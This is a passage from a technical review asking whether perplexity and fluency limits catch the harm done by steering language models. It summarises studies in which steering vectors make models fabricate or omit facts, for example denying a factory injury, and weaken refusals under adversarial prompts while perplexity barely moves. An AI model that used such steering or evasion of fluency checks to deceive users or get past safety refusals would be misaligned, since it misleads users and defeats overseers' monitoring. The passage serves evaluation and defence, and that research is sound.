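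A stricter limit might have done better. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by 5%, which is below the average rise here, so their limit would have rejected at least one of these settings and perhaps many. Comparing the 56 pairs of perplexity and GSM8K results would show whether it would have rejected the settings that impaired arithmetic. Until someone does that, the audit supports only the conclusion that a perplexity limit loose enough to allow substantial steering can miss a serious loss of arithmetic, and that a tighter limit might catch some of that loss in some models.

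In another test, Raj generated 20 random vectors for each of his 109 distinct nonzero settings. He adjusted their strength until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The random vectors barely changed the target behaviour, so the amount of disturbance is a poor guide to its effect. The test measured behaviour rather than abilities, but it is a good reason to doubt that two settings with the same amount of disturbance will do the same damage.

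### Free writing at accepted settings

The behavioural tests and the budget used fixed answer choices. To test ordinary writing, Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, again using the 3-point settings. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, with the source model and setting hidden.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
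|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it did not increase refusal. Hallucination rose in both directions, so subtracting its vector to make answers more reliable would have made them slightly less reliable. This may be because steering in either direction harms the model's recall. But the rise is only 0.22 points, and Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so it could also be noise.

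These scores leave out some of the worst responses. With Llama 3.1, seven of the 24 prompts under reduced refusal and five of the 24 under increased hallucination produced text that had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed those prompts from all three columns to keep the comparison fair. Both settings had met the 3-point budget when he chose them, and reference perplexity could not have revealed the problem either, because the model never has to end its own text in that test. A check on output length would have found it.

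### When the damage is visible

The Auto Steer evaluation is a useful comparison because the damage was much larger. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a request such as "be funny", generates examples with and without that quality, finds sparse-autoencoder features that separate them, and returns a set of changes to those features.

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues tested it with 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it followed the request.

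| Model and method | Requested behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, request in the prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, request in the prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
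| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

The paper's headline drops, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, are measured from prompting to Auto Steer. Auto Steer scores about 18 and 12 points lower than the unsteered models.

On the smaller model, average coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2, or minimal coherence on the rubric, and almost any sensible limit would have rejected it. The individual requests mostly fit the same pattern. Steering for humour reduced coherence to 1.4 and accuracy to 32.2%, and steering for an educational style reduced them to 1.7 and 24.7%, about chance for four options.

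The larger model is a harder case. Under Auto Steer it averaged 3.9, close to the rubric's "mostly coherent" level, yet it lost 12 points of accuracy. A minimum of 4 would have narrowly excluded that setting but allowed the combination of prompting and steering, which scored 4.4 and still lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

Coherence was also a poor predictor of whether an individual answer was right. Its correlation with accuracy across responses was about 0.30 for both models, so it explains roughly 9% of the variation. Sprejer and colleagues say this confirms that a loss of coherence directly predicts a loss of reasoning ability, which overstates a correlation of that size. Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring, because answers without the required answer tag counted as wrong and missing tags were strongly associated with incoherent text. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore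 come from answers that the models worked out but failed to present.

The study did not measure perplexity, and its coherence rubric also covers organisation and the linking of ideas, so a measure of fluency alone might have given less warning. The study also tested only the tool's default strength. A weaker setting might have preserved both coherence and accuracy, and without testing a range of strengths, nobody can tell which would have started to fall first.

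### Different methods, different damage

A steering method can also lose little fluency but more on another measure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. A judge scored each response from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for relevance to the user's instruction. On the 2-billion-parameter model, A-PSR, a method that learns how strongly to steer each token, lost only 0.07 in fluency but 0.48 in relevance. Ordinary difference-in-means steering, a simpler method, lost more fluency (0.26) but less relevance (0.27).

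The comparison is slightly unfair to A-PSR because it also inserted the requested concept far more successfully, with a gain of 1.31 against 0.31, and adding an unrelated concept to an answer naturally makes it less relevant. But a fluency limit would not have detected that the model's answers were becoming less relevant to users' questions.

Yang and colleagues also ranked the methods by the damage they did on each of eleven measures, including MMLU and a mathematics benchmark. The rankings agreed only partly for the smaller model and more closely for the 9-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that the smaller model already failed many of the harder questions, so steering had less accuracy to remove. If so, an operator should build a budget from questions that the unsteered model usually gets right.

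The damage can also vary between vectors of the same kind, so a budget tested on one vector does not carry over to another. In a small experiment in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), steering Gemma 3 12B along each of three sparse-autoencoder directions at the same nominal strength reduced its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The lowest score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

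### Budgets depend on their benchmarks

Fluency limits can fairly be defended on the grounds that capability budgets also miss whatever they don't test, whether the test is perplexity on a reference text or a set of benchmarks. In Raj's audit, every setting that lost arithmetic had first met a 3-point budget on three benchmarks.

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose each method's strength by its effect alone, then checked accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks of reading, knowledge and language understanding. Contrastive Activation Addition passed that check on all four models in their summary of results, and Inference-Time Intervention failed it on all four. A pass does not show that a model can still write out a solution to a mathematics problem.

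The reply is right about coverage, but a budget lists the abilities it covers, so an operator can see that arithmetic is missing and add it. A budget also measures the loss in terms that matter to users. A three-point drop in accuracy means three more wrong answers per hundred benchmark questions, while a 7% rise in perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed change in performance on any task.

Adding an ability to the budget can take hundreds of test questions. If steering changes whether the answer is right on a fifth of GSM8K problems, an operator would need to test about 850 problems before even a measured loss of zero could pass a 3-point budget. Testing nine coefficients on the full set of 1,319 test problems would mean generating nearly 12,000 written solutions, which takes far more compute than a reference perplexity test.

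## Whether perplexity registers false statements

A perplexity limit catches false statements only when they are improbable enough to push perplexity over it, so it works for some facts and fails for many others. An operator may hope to rely on it because most of what a deployed model writes has no answer key like the ones benchmarks use to reveal lost abilities.

### Probable words and true words

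Training adjusts a language model to give high probability to the words people wrote, so truth affects the result only indirectly. Thousands of web pages place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the few that place it elsewhere give different locations, so the true word becomes the most probable one. For a fact that appears on one page or none, the model has to rely on the words that usually appear in similar sentences. The probabilities below are invented, and the loss is the negative log probability used in the perplexity formula.

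| Sentence to complete | Next word | True? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Rome | no | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| The hotel's first manager was called | John | no | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| The hotel's first manager was called | Ingrid | yes | 0.001 | 6.9 |

Perplexity is clearly high in the Rome example, but it is lower for the false "John" than for the true "Ingrid". Popular misconceptions can be even harder to detect with perplexity, because people repeat them so often that the false word may be the most probable one.

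Perplexity most directly measures how familiar the wording is. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used it in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* to estimate how far a statement is from a model's training text. They checked this estimate on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that its perplexity on a statement correlated strongly with how often the statement's word sequences appeared in that data. They then altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order, translating them or negating them. A typo makes a statement less familiar without changing whether it is true, while adding "not" reverses its truth but changes little of the wording.

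Reading truth from the model's activations instead of its probabilities only partly avoids this problem. Haller and colleagues trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers were almost perfect on simple statements in their original wording, but they got worse as perplexity rose. The same decline appeared in all four model families tested. Steering that gives a model an unusual style might therefore also make its false statements harder to detect from its activations, although Haller and colleagues did not test steering.

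### One false word among a hundred

Even an improbable false word may barely raise perplexity, because perplexity depends on the average loss across all tokens. A 100-token answer with a mean loss of 1.0 has a perplexity of 2.72. If steering replaces one true word with a false one, and the loss at that position rises from 1 to 5, the mean becomes 1.04 and the perplexity 2.83, a rise of about 4%.

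A perplexity limit of 1.5 times the baseline lets the mean loss per token rise by ln 1.5, or 0.405. Over 100 tokens, the total loss can therefore rise by 40.5. Each false word adds about 4, so a 100-token answer needs about ten false words to reach the limit, and a longer answer needs proportionally more.

| Tokens in the answer | Perplexity ratio with one false word | False words needed to exceed a ratio of 1.5 |
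|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.49 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 11 |
| 400 | 1.01 | 41 |

Lowering the limit to 1.04 would not solve this. A change of that size is well within the variation that Saadatinia and colleagues saw when they rebuilt a vector from new examples. Harmless changes of style also lower the probability of the text. If an enthusiasm vector replaces "clean" with "spotless" and the probability falls as much as it did with the false word, perplexity rises by the same 4%.

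The table also assumes that the rest of the answer stays the same, but later words usually fit the error, so a whole false paragraph may contain only one improbable word. For example, once GPT-2-XL had placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the dome of St Peter's was a natural thing to mention next.

An operator can avoid the dilution by looking at the largest loss in each answer instead of the mean. That would pick out "Rome" in an answer of any length, but also "Ingrid" and many other unusual names and numbers that the model got right.

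### A proof from copying tasks

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that some errors of this kind are unavoidable in a simple task. The model reads a string of zeros and ones and has to copy it exactly, so there is no doubt about what counts as correct. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a long string that the model copies correctly, always choosing the next bit with a probability comfortably above one half.
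2. Flip one bit of the input. An earlier theorem about Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, implies that if the string is long enough, such a small change can barely move the output probabilities.
3. The model therefore still writes out the original string, which is now wrong in one place.
4. When the model scores the correct answer, only one position has a large loss. As the string grows, the average over all positions approaches the average for the string it copied correctly.

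Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives the right bit a probability of 0.999 at 999 positions and the flipped bit a probability of 0.001. The mean loss is 0.0079 and the perplexity is 1.008, almost the minimum of 1, although the copy is wrong. If the model is completely confident on the original string, the log perplexity of the failed copy tends to zero as the length increases.

The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers (models that predict each token from the ones before it) whose positional encoding meets a condition that most current schemes satisfy. The main proof also assumes greedy decoding. In experiments with a small Transformer trained for copying and Gemma 3 4B, Veličković and colleagues compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, their perplexities grew closer, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply.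 The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to the output.

This proves that errors with very low perplexity must exist for any model that confidently copies some arbitrarily long string. The proof does not show how common they are. Exact copying is also different from factual truth, and none of the models was steered, so the proof only suggests that similar errors could pass a perplexity limit on steering.

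A second part of the same paper bears more closely on steering, because it deals with changes in confidence. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Its log perplexity on the correct answers is

ln(perplexity) = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

A model that is right 90% of the time but gives its answers a probability of only 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.74. If its accuracy falls to 80% while its confidence rises to 0.8, its perplexity falls to 1.65. An intervention that made an underconfident model more confident could therefore reduce its accuracy by ten percentage points and still lower its perplexity, even when the operator measures perplexity on the correct answers.

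Whether this happens in practice depends on how familiar the inputs are. Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, the correlation between log perplexity and a score for accuracy was −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was 0.31, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. Steering also moves a model away from its training conditions, which is a reason for caution, but results from a small model on this task are weak evidence about factual statements by a chatbot.

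### Perplexity as a hallucination detector

Researchers have also tested perplexity directly as a way to detect hallucinations, which are statements that sound plausible but are false or unsupported. The usual score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so researchers can use it to compare detectors with different scales.

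Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, used perplexity as one baseline for their detector, the Truthfulness Separator Vector. Their method trains a vector on a few dozen labelled answers and adds it to the activations after the model has finished writing, to make true and false answers easier to tell apart without changing the text. They tested two unsteered models on four sets of questions and counted an answer as true if it was similar enough to a reference answer.

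| Questions | Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, Qwen2.5 7B | Trained detector, Llama 3.1 8B | Trained detector, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 71.4% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 87.3% |
| TriviaQA | 76.3% | 50.2% | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| SciQ (science) | 52.6% | 53.4% | 85.8% | 82.0% |
| NQ Open (search queries) | 50.3% | 51.2% | 76.1% | 73.8% |

With Llama, perplexity was the second best of eleven baselines on TruthfulQA and the third best on TriviaQA, but the worst on the other two datasets. The TriviaQA result fits the idea that probability follows truth for well-known facts. However, perplexity was not similarly useful on the same questions with Qwen, so an operator cannot assume that the correlation holds across models. The trained detector's results show that the activations contained usable information about truth that perplexity did not capture.

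An AUROC of 76.3% can also mean that perplexity misses most false answers. If log perplexity follows a bell curve among true answers and another of the same width among false ones, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the true answers would catch only about 26% of the false ones. At an AUROC of 50.3%, it would catch about 5% of the false ones too.

A fluency limit can use perplexity averaged over hundreds of answers, so even a weak tendency for false statements to have higher perplexity could produce a measurable rise. But steering also changes perplexity for other reasons. Li and colleagues' steering, for example, raised perplexity on web text while making the model's answers more truthful. An operator who took that rise as a sign of falsehood would have been wrong.

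### Invented facts in summaries

Summarisation is a good setting for measuring false statements caused by steering, because each summary can be checked against its source text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors changed topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability, at coefficients from −5 to 5.

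Braun and colleagues read the outputs and describe two stages of damage. The model first invents facts that suit the steering, such as good news in a summary steered towards positive sentiment. At higher steering strengths, it repeats words associated with the vector. If the stages always came in that order, a limit set where repetition begins would still allow invented facts.

To validate their automatic measures, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rate summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source and for fluency. Each figure is an average over 250 samples. Distinct-2, a measure of repetition, is the number of different two-word sequences in a summary divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

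| Coefficient | Faithfulness | Fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Fluency fell at least as far as faithfulness at almost every steering coefficient. At 1.5, fluency had fallen by 0.29 and faithfulness by 0.09. A limit on judged fluency would have worked here. Requiring a score of at least 0.9 would have accepted coefficients from −1 to 1, where faithfulness was never more than 0.04 below the unsteered level.

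These ratings probably come from the readability vector, since the summaries became much simpler as the coefficient rose, and that would make them an easy case. Braun and colleagues found that sentiment vectors cause far more invented facts than readability vectors do. This makes sense because it is easier to keep the facts intact when simplifying a sentence than when turning bad news into good news.

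In one example, Llama 3.2 1B summarizes a text about Finnair's flights over Ukraine around the time of the MH17 disaster, when a passenger jet came down there. The unsteered summary describes criticism of the airline on social media. With a sentiment coefficient of 1.5, the summary reports that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Both summaries contradict themselves about where the airline flew, so this small model was unreliable even without steering. Still, the change from criticism to praise matched the direction of the steering, and the text remained readable.

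Standard summary scores may not detect such a change. Braun and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries stayed about as similar to human-written ones under sentiment steering between −1.5 and 1.5. Similarity was measured partly by counting shared words and phrases, and replacing "criticised" with "praised" changes few of them.

The judged scores compare fluency with faithfulness directly, but probably for only one vector. The account of invented facts appearing first rests on examples, so it only suggests that sentiment vectors would do worse. Neither compares faithfulness with perplexity at each steering strength. Raj's hallucination scores, which rose slightly whichever way he steered, are also only suggestive.

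### Deception at each steering strength

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of perplexity and false statements. Luikham gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct a fact and a reason to hide it, then asked about the fact. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard on a press has injured a worker. Reporting the failure would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

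The study covers two kinds of deception, fabrication (asserting something false) and omission (leaving out relevant facts). For each kind, Luikham built steering vectors from the difference in activations between deceptive and honest examples. Some examples came from prompts that told the model to deceive, and others from prompts that only gave it an incentive. He took activations either at the last token of the prompt or across the response, giving four vectors for each kind of deception. He scaled the vectors to a common length and added them at every token in layers 19 to 32.

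GPT-4.1 Mini, another OpenAI model, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for fabrication, omission and coherence. Luikham also measured reference perplexity on WikiText-2 at every steering strength. The table shows results for the fabrication vector, which was built from instructed examples at the last prompt token and tested on prompts that gave an incentive to deceive but no instruction to deceive.

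| Coefficient | Fabrication | Coherence | Perplexity | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 3.7 | 100 | 13.85 | 2.88 |
| −1 | 1.3 | 100 | 7.28 | 1.51 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 100 | 5.23 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 6.2 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 61.4 | 99 | 5.78 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 84.8 | 97 | 9.12 | 1.90 |
| 1.5 | 78.7 | 95 | 15.84 | 3.29 |

A coefficient of 0.5 raises the average fabrication score to ten times the unsteered score, while perplexity rises by 20% and coherence drops by one point. A perplexity limit of 1.5 would accept this setting but narrowly reject a coefficient of −1, where the model fabricates less than it does without steering. Even when the prompt told the model to answer honestly, a coefficient of 0.5 raised fabrication from 0.4 to 44.8, while coherence fell from 95 to 90.

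The other vectors show the same pattern. At a coefficient of 0.5, all eight increased the kind of deception they were built for, with perplexity ratios between 1.11 and 1.30. At −0.5, all eight reduced deception, but three had ratios between 1.58 and 1.66. A limit of 1.5 would therefore accept every setting that increased deception and reject three that reduced it, although those three may deserve rejection for the damage they do to ordinary prediction.

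As a control, six random vectors at a coefficient of 1.5 raised perplexity by 21% to 27%, slightly more than the fabrication vector did at 0.5. Their average fabrication scores were between 3.4 and 7.4, close to the unsteered 6.2. The fabrication vector therefore made the model fabricate heavily while the random vectors left it about as honest as before, even though their effects on perplexity were nearly the same.

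Omission is even harder to detect with perplexity, because an answer can mislead without saying anything false. One omission vector raised the omission score from 49.7 to 76.8 at a perplexity ratio of 1.11. The exact scores are uncertain because the judge sometimes penalised answers for leaving out details the user did not need. On a sample of 120 answers, Luikham and the judge agreed on whether an answer was deceptive 82% of the time for omission and 85% for fabrication.

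The judge also scored badly damaged text as too coherent. For a group of low-coherence answers, the average human score was about 24 and the judge's was about 50. This error matters most at the strongest settings. At the 0.5 setting, the average coherence was 99 out of 100, so few answers could have been badly damaged even if the judge had halved the penalty for each.

A stricter limit might have worked better. Of the fabrication vector's tested coefficients in the table, a limit of 1.1 would accept only −0.5 and 0. But the table has no coefficients between 0 and 0.5, and nobody knows how much the model would fabricate at 0.2, where perplexity might well stay within the limit. A limit of 1.1 would also rule out much of the steering that operators find useful.

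The more serious gap in the evidence is the lack of output perplexity measurements. WikiText-2 contains no questions about factory accidents, so these figures don't show how probable the false answers were. An unsteered scorer given the incident report would assign the word "No" a low probability. If it gave "No" a probability of 0.05 and the honest "Yes" 0.9, that difference alone would raise the perplexity of a 40-token answer by about 7.5%, and any further improbable words would add to it. An operator who gave the scorer the full prompt might therefore see some sign of the false answer, but Luikham did not run this test.

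The vectors were also built to cause deception. The study shows that settings with modest perplexity can produce a lot of false text, so a fluency limit does not guarantee truth. The study doesn't show how often a vector for humour or brevity would have the same effect. The results come from one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, which Luikham did not confirm were realistic.

### Three kinds of specificity

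Ordinary vectors can also make a model easier to mislead, and a test has to look for this separately. Goyal and Daumé provide a way to organise such tests. Specificity is the degree to which steering changes only the intended behaviour, and they divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities. Perplexity and benchmark accuracy belong here.
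- Control specificity means that the model keeps behaviours closely related to the one being changed.
- Robust specificity means that it still keeps those related behaviours when the inputs are unusual or designed to cause failure.

For each kind, they subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score on the same test. A setting can do well on the first comparison and badly on the last.

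Goyal and Daumé's faithfulness experiment shows how this works for true and false answers. Many applications give a model documents to answer from, but the model sometimes answers from what it learned in training instead. Suppose a hotel restaurant used to open at seven, and a new notice in the prompt gives the time as eight. If the model answers "seven", Goyal and Daumé call this a faithfulness hallucination. Steering can make the model rely more on the notice.

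The general test consisted of perplexity, MMLU and the GSM8K mathematics problems. To test control specificity, the researchers asked questions without a document and checked whether the model could still answer from memory. To test robust specificity, they added irrelevant or misleading text and measured how often the model wrongly used it. In the hotel example, the added text could be a notice about a restaurant in another town.

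One study compared five ways of building the steering vector, including the usual difference of means, on instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering made the models follow updated documents more faithfully and largely preserved their fluency, benchmark accuracy and ability to answer from memory. But the steered models became substantially more likely to accept irrelevant or misleading information.

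A vector that increases trust in the prompt may not distinguish a notice that deserves trust from one that doesn't. The resulting error is also hard to detect in the text, because the wrong opening time is copied from the prompt, and a scorer given the same prompt may assign it a fairly high probability.

This experiment directly tests whether good general scores imply true answers under steering. In one respect it is a tougher test than Luikham's, because the operator was trying to make the model more accurate. Even together, perplexity, two capability benchmarks and a test of memory failed to detect the problem. The result is narrower than Luikham's, however, because it covers only answers to questions with misleading context. Goyal and Daumé ran a parallel experiment on overrefusal, in which steering has to preserve the related behaviour of refusing harmful requests.

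## Whether perplexity registers unsafe behaviour

A fluency limit does little to stop steering from weakening refusal, because a model can answer a harmful request in text that is as well formed and probable as a refusal. Some operators weaken refusal on purpose, because safety-trained models also refuse harmless requests, and others do so by accident when they steer with a vector meant for something else.

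### Steering against overrefusal

An overrefusing model might decline to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé steered four instruction-tuned models to answer such questions while still refusing harmful ones. They compared five methods:

- Difference of means builds the vector as Contrastive Activation Addition does.
- A linear probe takes its direction from a classifier that separates compliant answers from refusals.
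- A supervised steering vector comes from adjusting the vector until the wanted answers become probable.
- ReFT-r1 combines the probe's objective with the supervised one.
- Partial orthogonalisation finds a direction for false refusals, reduces its overlap with the direction for justified ones, and deletes the result from the activations instead of adding anything.

In the main experiment, Goyal and Daumé also trained the methods that add a vector on harmful requests paired with refusals, to preserve the refusals. They chose the coefficient that gave the widest gap in compliance between borderline harmless requests and harmful ones. They set no fluency limit, so their perplexity scores show what such a limit would have done.

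Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content, scored the safety of answers to harmful requests. The models received each request on its own and also combined with 25 adversarial prompts, texts written to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the range across the five methods, with changes in points out of 100.

| Model | Perplexity ratio | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
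|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.01 to 1.15 | −8 to +3 | +2 to +6 | −10 to +1 (from 97) | −30 to −19 (from 55) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.16 to 4.23 | −29 to −1 | −17 to −1 | −3 to +5 (from 88) | −18 to −5 (from 60) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 to 1.01 | −8 to +2 | +1 to +7 | −8 to +1 (from 95) | −15 to −8 (from 92) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.99 to 1.20 | −1 to 0 | 0 | +4 (from 92) | −16 to −10 (from 60) |

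Steering raised compliance with new borderline requests in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 4 and 32 points. On plain harmful requests, safety fell significantly in only four combinations. Under adversarial prompts it fell in all 20. (Gemma's zeros on GSM8K are uninformative, because the unsteered model already scored zero for failing to follow the answer format.)

A limit of 1.5 on the perplexity ratio would have accepted 19 of the 20 settings. It would have rejected only the supervised vector on Qwen, which greatly reduced MMLU and GSM8K scores but lowered safety under adversarial prompts by only five points, the smallest loss in the experiment. When Goyal and Daumé built that vector without the harmful examples, the perplexity ratio was only 1.28, but safety fell by 22 points. A stricter limit of 1.05 doesn't help either, because the 11 settings it accepts lost an average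 of 15 points and the nine it rejects lost an average of 16.

One objection is that this perplexity test could not have detected unsafe behaviour, because it scored no answers to harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé scored answers to ordinary instructions instead, because a model that met every harmful request with "I cannot answer" might look misleadingly fluent. That is a sensible way to measure fluency. An operator who scored the answers to harmful requests separately might see a change in perplexity, but it could be in the wrong direction.

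Goyal and Daumé suggest why the loss appears only under adversarial prompts. They plotted Qwen's activations along the two directions that explain most of the variation. Harmful requests with adversarial wording lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests probably increases it for the disguised harmful ones too. A two-dimensional plot cannot prove this, but the explanation fits the results and involves no drop in fluency.

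### Harmful answers with lower perplexity than refusals

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) measured perplexity on the harmful requests themselves. The method rotates activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane is the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The other captures how that direction varies from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in 10-degree steps around the full circle in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing to complying and back.

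The unsteered model then scored the steered text. With the variant that rotates only activations already pointing towards refusal, perplexity stayed near its unsteered level at angles where the model refused and fell below that level at angles where the model complied. Vu and Nguyen conclude that the model still assigns higher probability to harmful text, which it learned in its original training, than to the refusals it learned later.

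That conclusion needs care, because perplexity measures how predictable each token is on average, not how probable the whole answer is. Suppose a refusal has 60 tokens with a mean loss of 0.7, and a harmful answer has 200 tokens. The harmful answer's first token has a probability of 0.001, but the rest are easy to predict once the answer has begun, with a mean loss of 0.5.

| Answer | Total loss | Mean loss | Perplexity |
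|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 42.0 | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| Harmful answer | 106.4 | 0.53 | 1.70 |

The harmful answer has lower perplexity, although the unsteered model would begin it only once in a thousand attempts. Steering only has to change the first few words, because the model then continues the answer with its ordinary fluency.

These invented figures give a perplexity ratio of 0.85, which passes any upper bound above 1 and the floor of about 0.5 that would catch many repetitive loops. Selecting the setting with the lowest perplexity would therefore select the one that removed the refusals. A fall in perplexity on harmful requests could in principle serve as a warning, but counting how many of those requests the model answers is simpler.

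The finding may not hold elsewhere. Refusals are usually shorter than full answers, and short texts tend to have higher perplexity. Vu and Nguyen's formula also joins the prompt to the answer, and if the average includes the prompt's tokens, length alone could produce the result. For example, if a 20-token prompt has a mean loss of 4 and the answer tokens have a mean loss of 0.5, the perplexity is 3.96 with a 60-token refusal and 2.05 with a 300-token answer, although the refusal and the answer are equally predictable. The published curves do not separate this effect from a real difference between harmful text and refusals.

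Stronger or cruder steering can reverse the pattern. When Saadatinia and colleagues removed every refusal from Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose sharply. A different scoring model could also change the result, particularly one trained on little harmful text. Goyal and Daumé's concern about bare refusals depends on a stock phrase such as "I cannot answer" having low perplexity, which it may well have if it is short and almost identical every time. An operator therefore can't assume that a loss of refusals will raise or lower perplexity.

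In Vu and Nguyen's experiments, perplexity clearly indicated a breakdown in only one of two small models. When they rotated all activations, Llama 3.2 3B answered English prompts with refusal phrases in assorted languages, yet its perplexity stayed fairly close to the unsteered level. Qwen2.5 3B broke down in a similar way, mostly in Chinese, but its perplexity was far above normal over more than half the circle.

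### Vectors for unrelated behaviours

Steering can weaken a model's refusals even when the operator did not intend to affect them. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited Contrastive Activation Addition on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and preference for immediate rewards, and applied them at coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

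With plain requests, steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple adversarial prompts, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. A vector's effect on safety was hard to predict from the name of the behaviour it targeted. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, as one might guess, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them safer.

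Li, Fastowski and colleagues did not report perplexity, but their judge, GPT-4o-mini, also flagged answers as incomprehensible. In 99.8% of their result files, fewer than 5% of answers were incomprehensible, and no file reached 20%. A filter for collapsed text would therefore have accepted almost every setting.

A capability budget might have ruled out more of the steering vectors. The audit's results include a fall of 8.5 points in MMLU accuracy for Llama 2 7B and a rise of 12.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B, although it describes accuracy as virtually unchanged. The larger Qwen models are a better test of whether steering can weaken refusal without much loss of capability. They lost at most about three points with the vectors tested on MMLU, and were among the models whose safety changed most under adversarial prompts.

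The direction of a vector explained much of its effect. For each model, the researchers calculated the cosine between every steering vector and the refusal direction. A negative cosine means the vector pushes activations away from refusal. In one adversarial setting, the correlation between this cosine and the rise in attack success per unit of the steering coefficient was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models. The smallest model showed this correlation only in the other settings. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent enough to be useful, and an operator can calculate the cosine before generating any text.

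In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed towards refusal sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while one that pointed away from refusal reduced them.

### Removing the part that weakens refusal

If the harm comes from one component of a vector, an operator may be able to remove it and keep the rest. The simplest attempt removes the refusal direction. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

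v′ = v − (r · v) r

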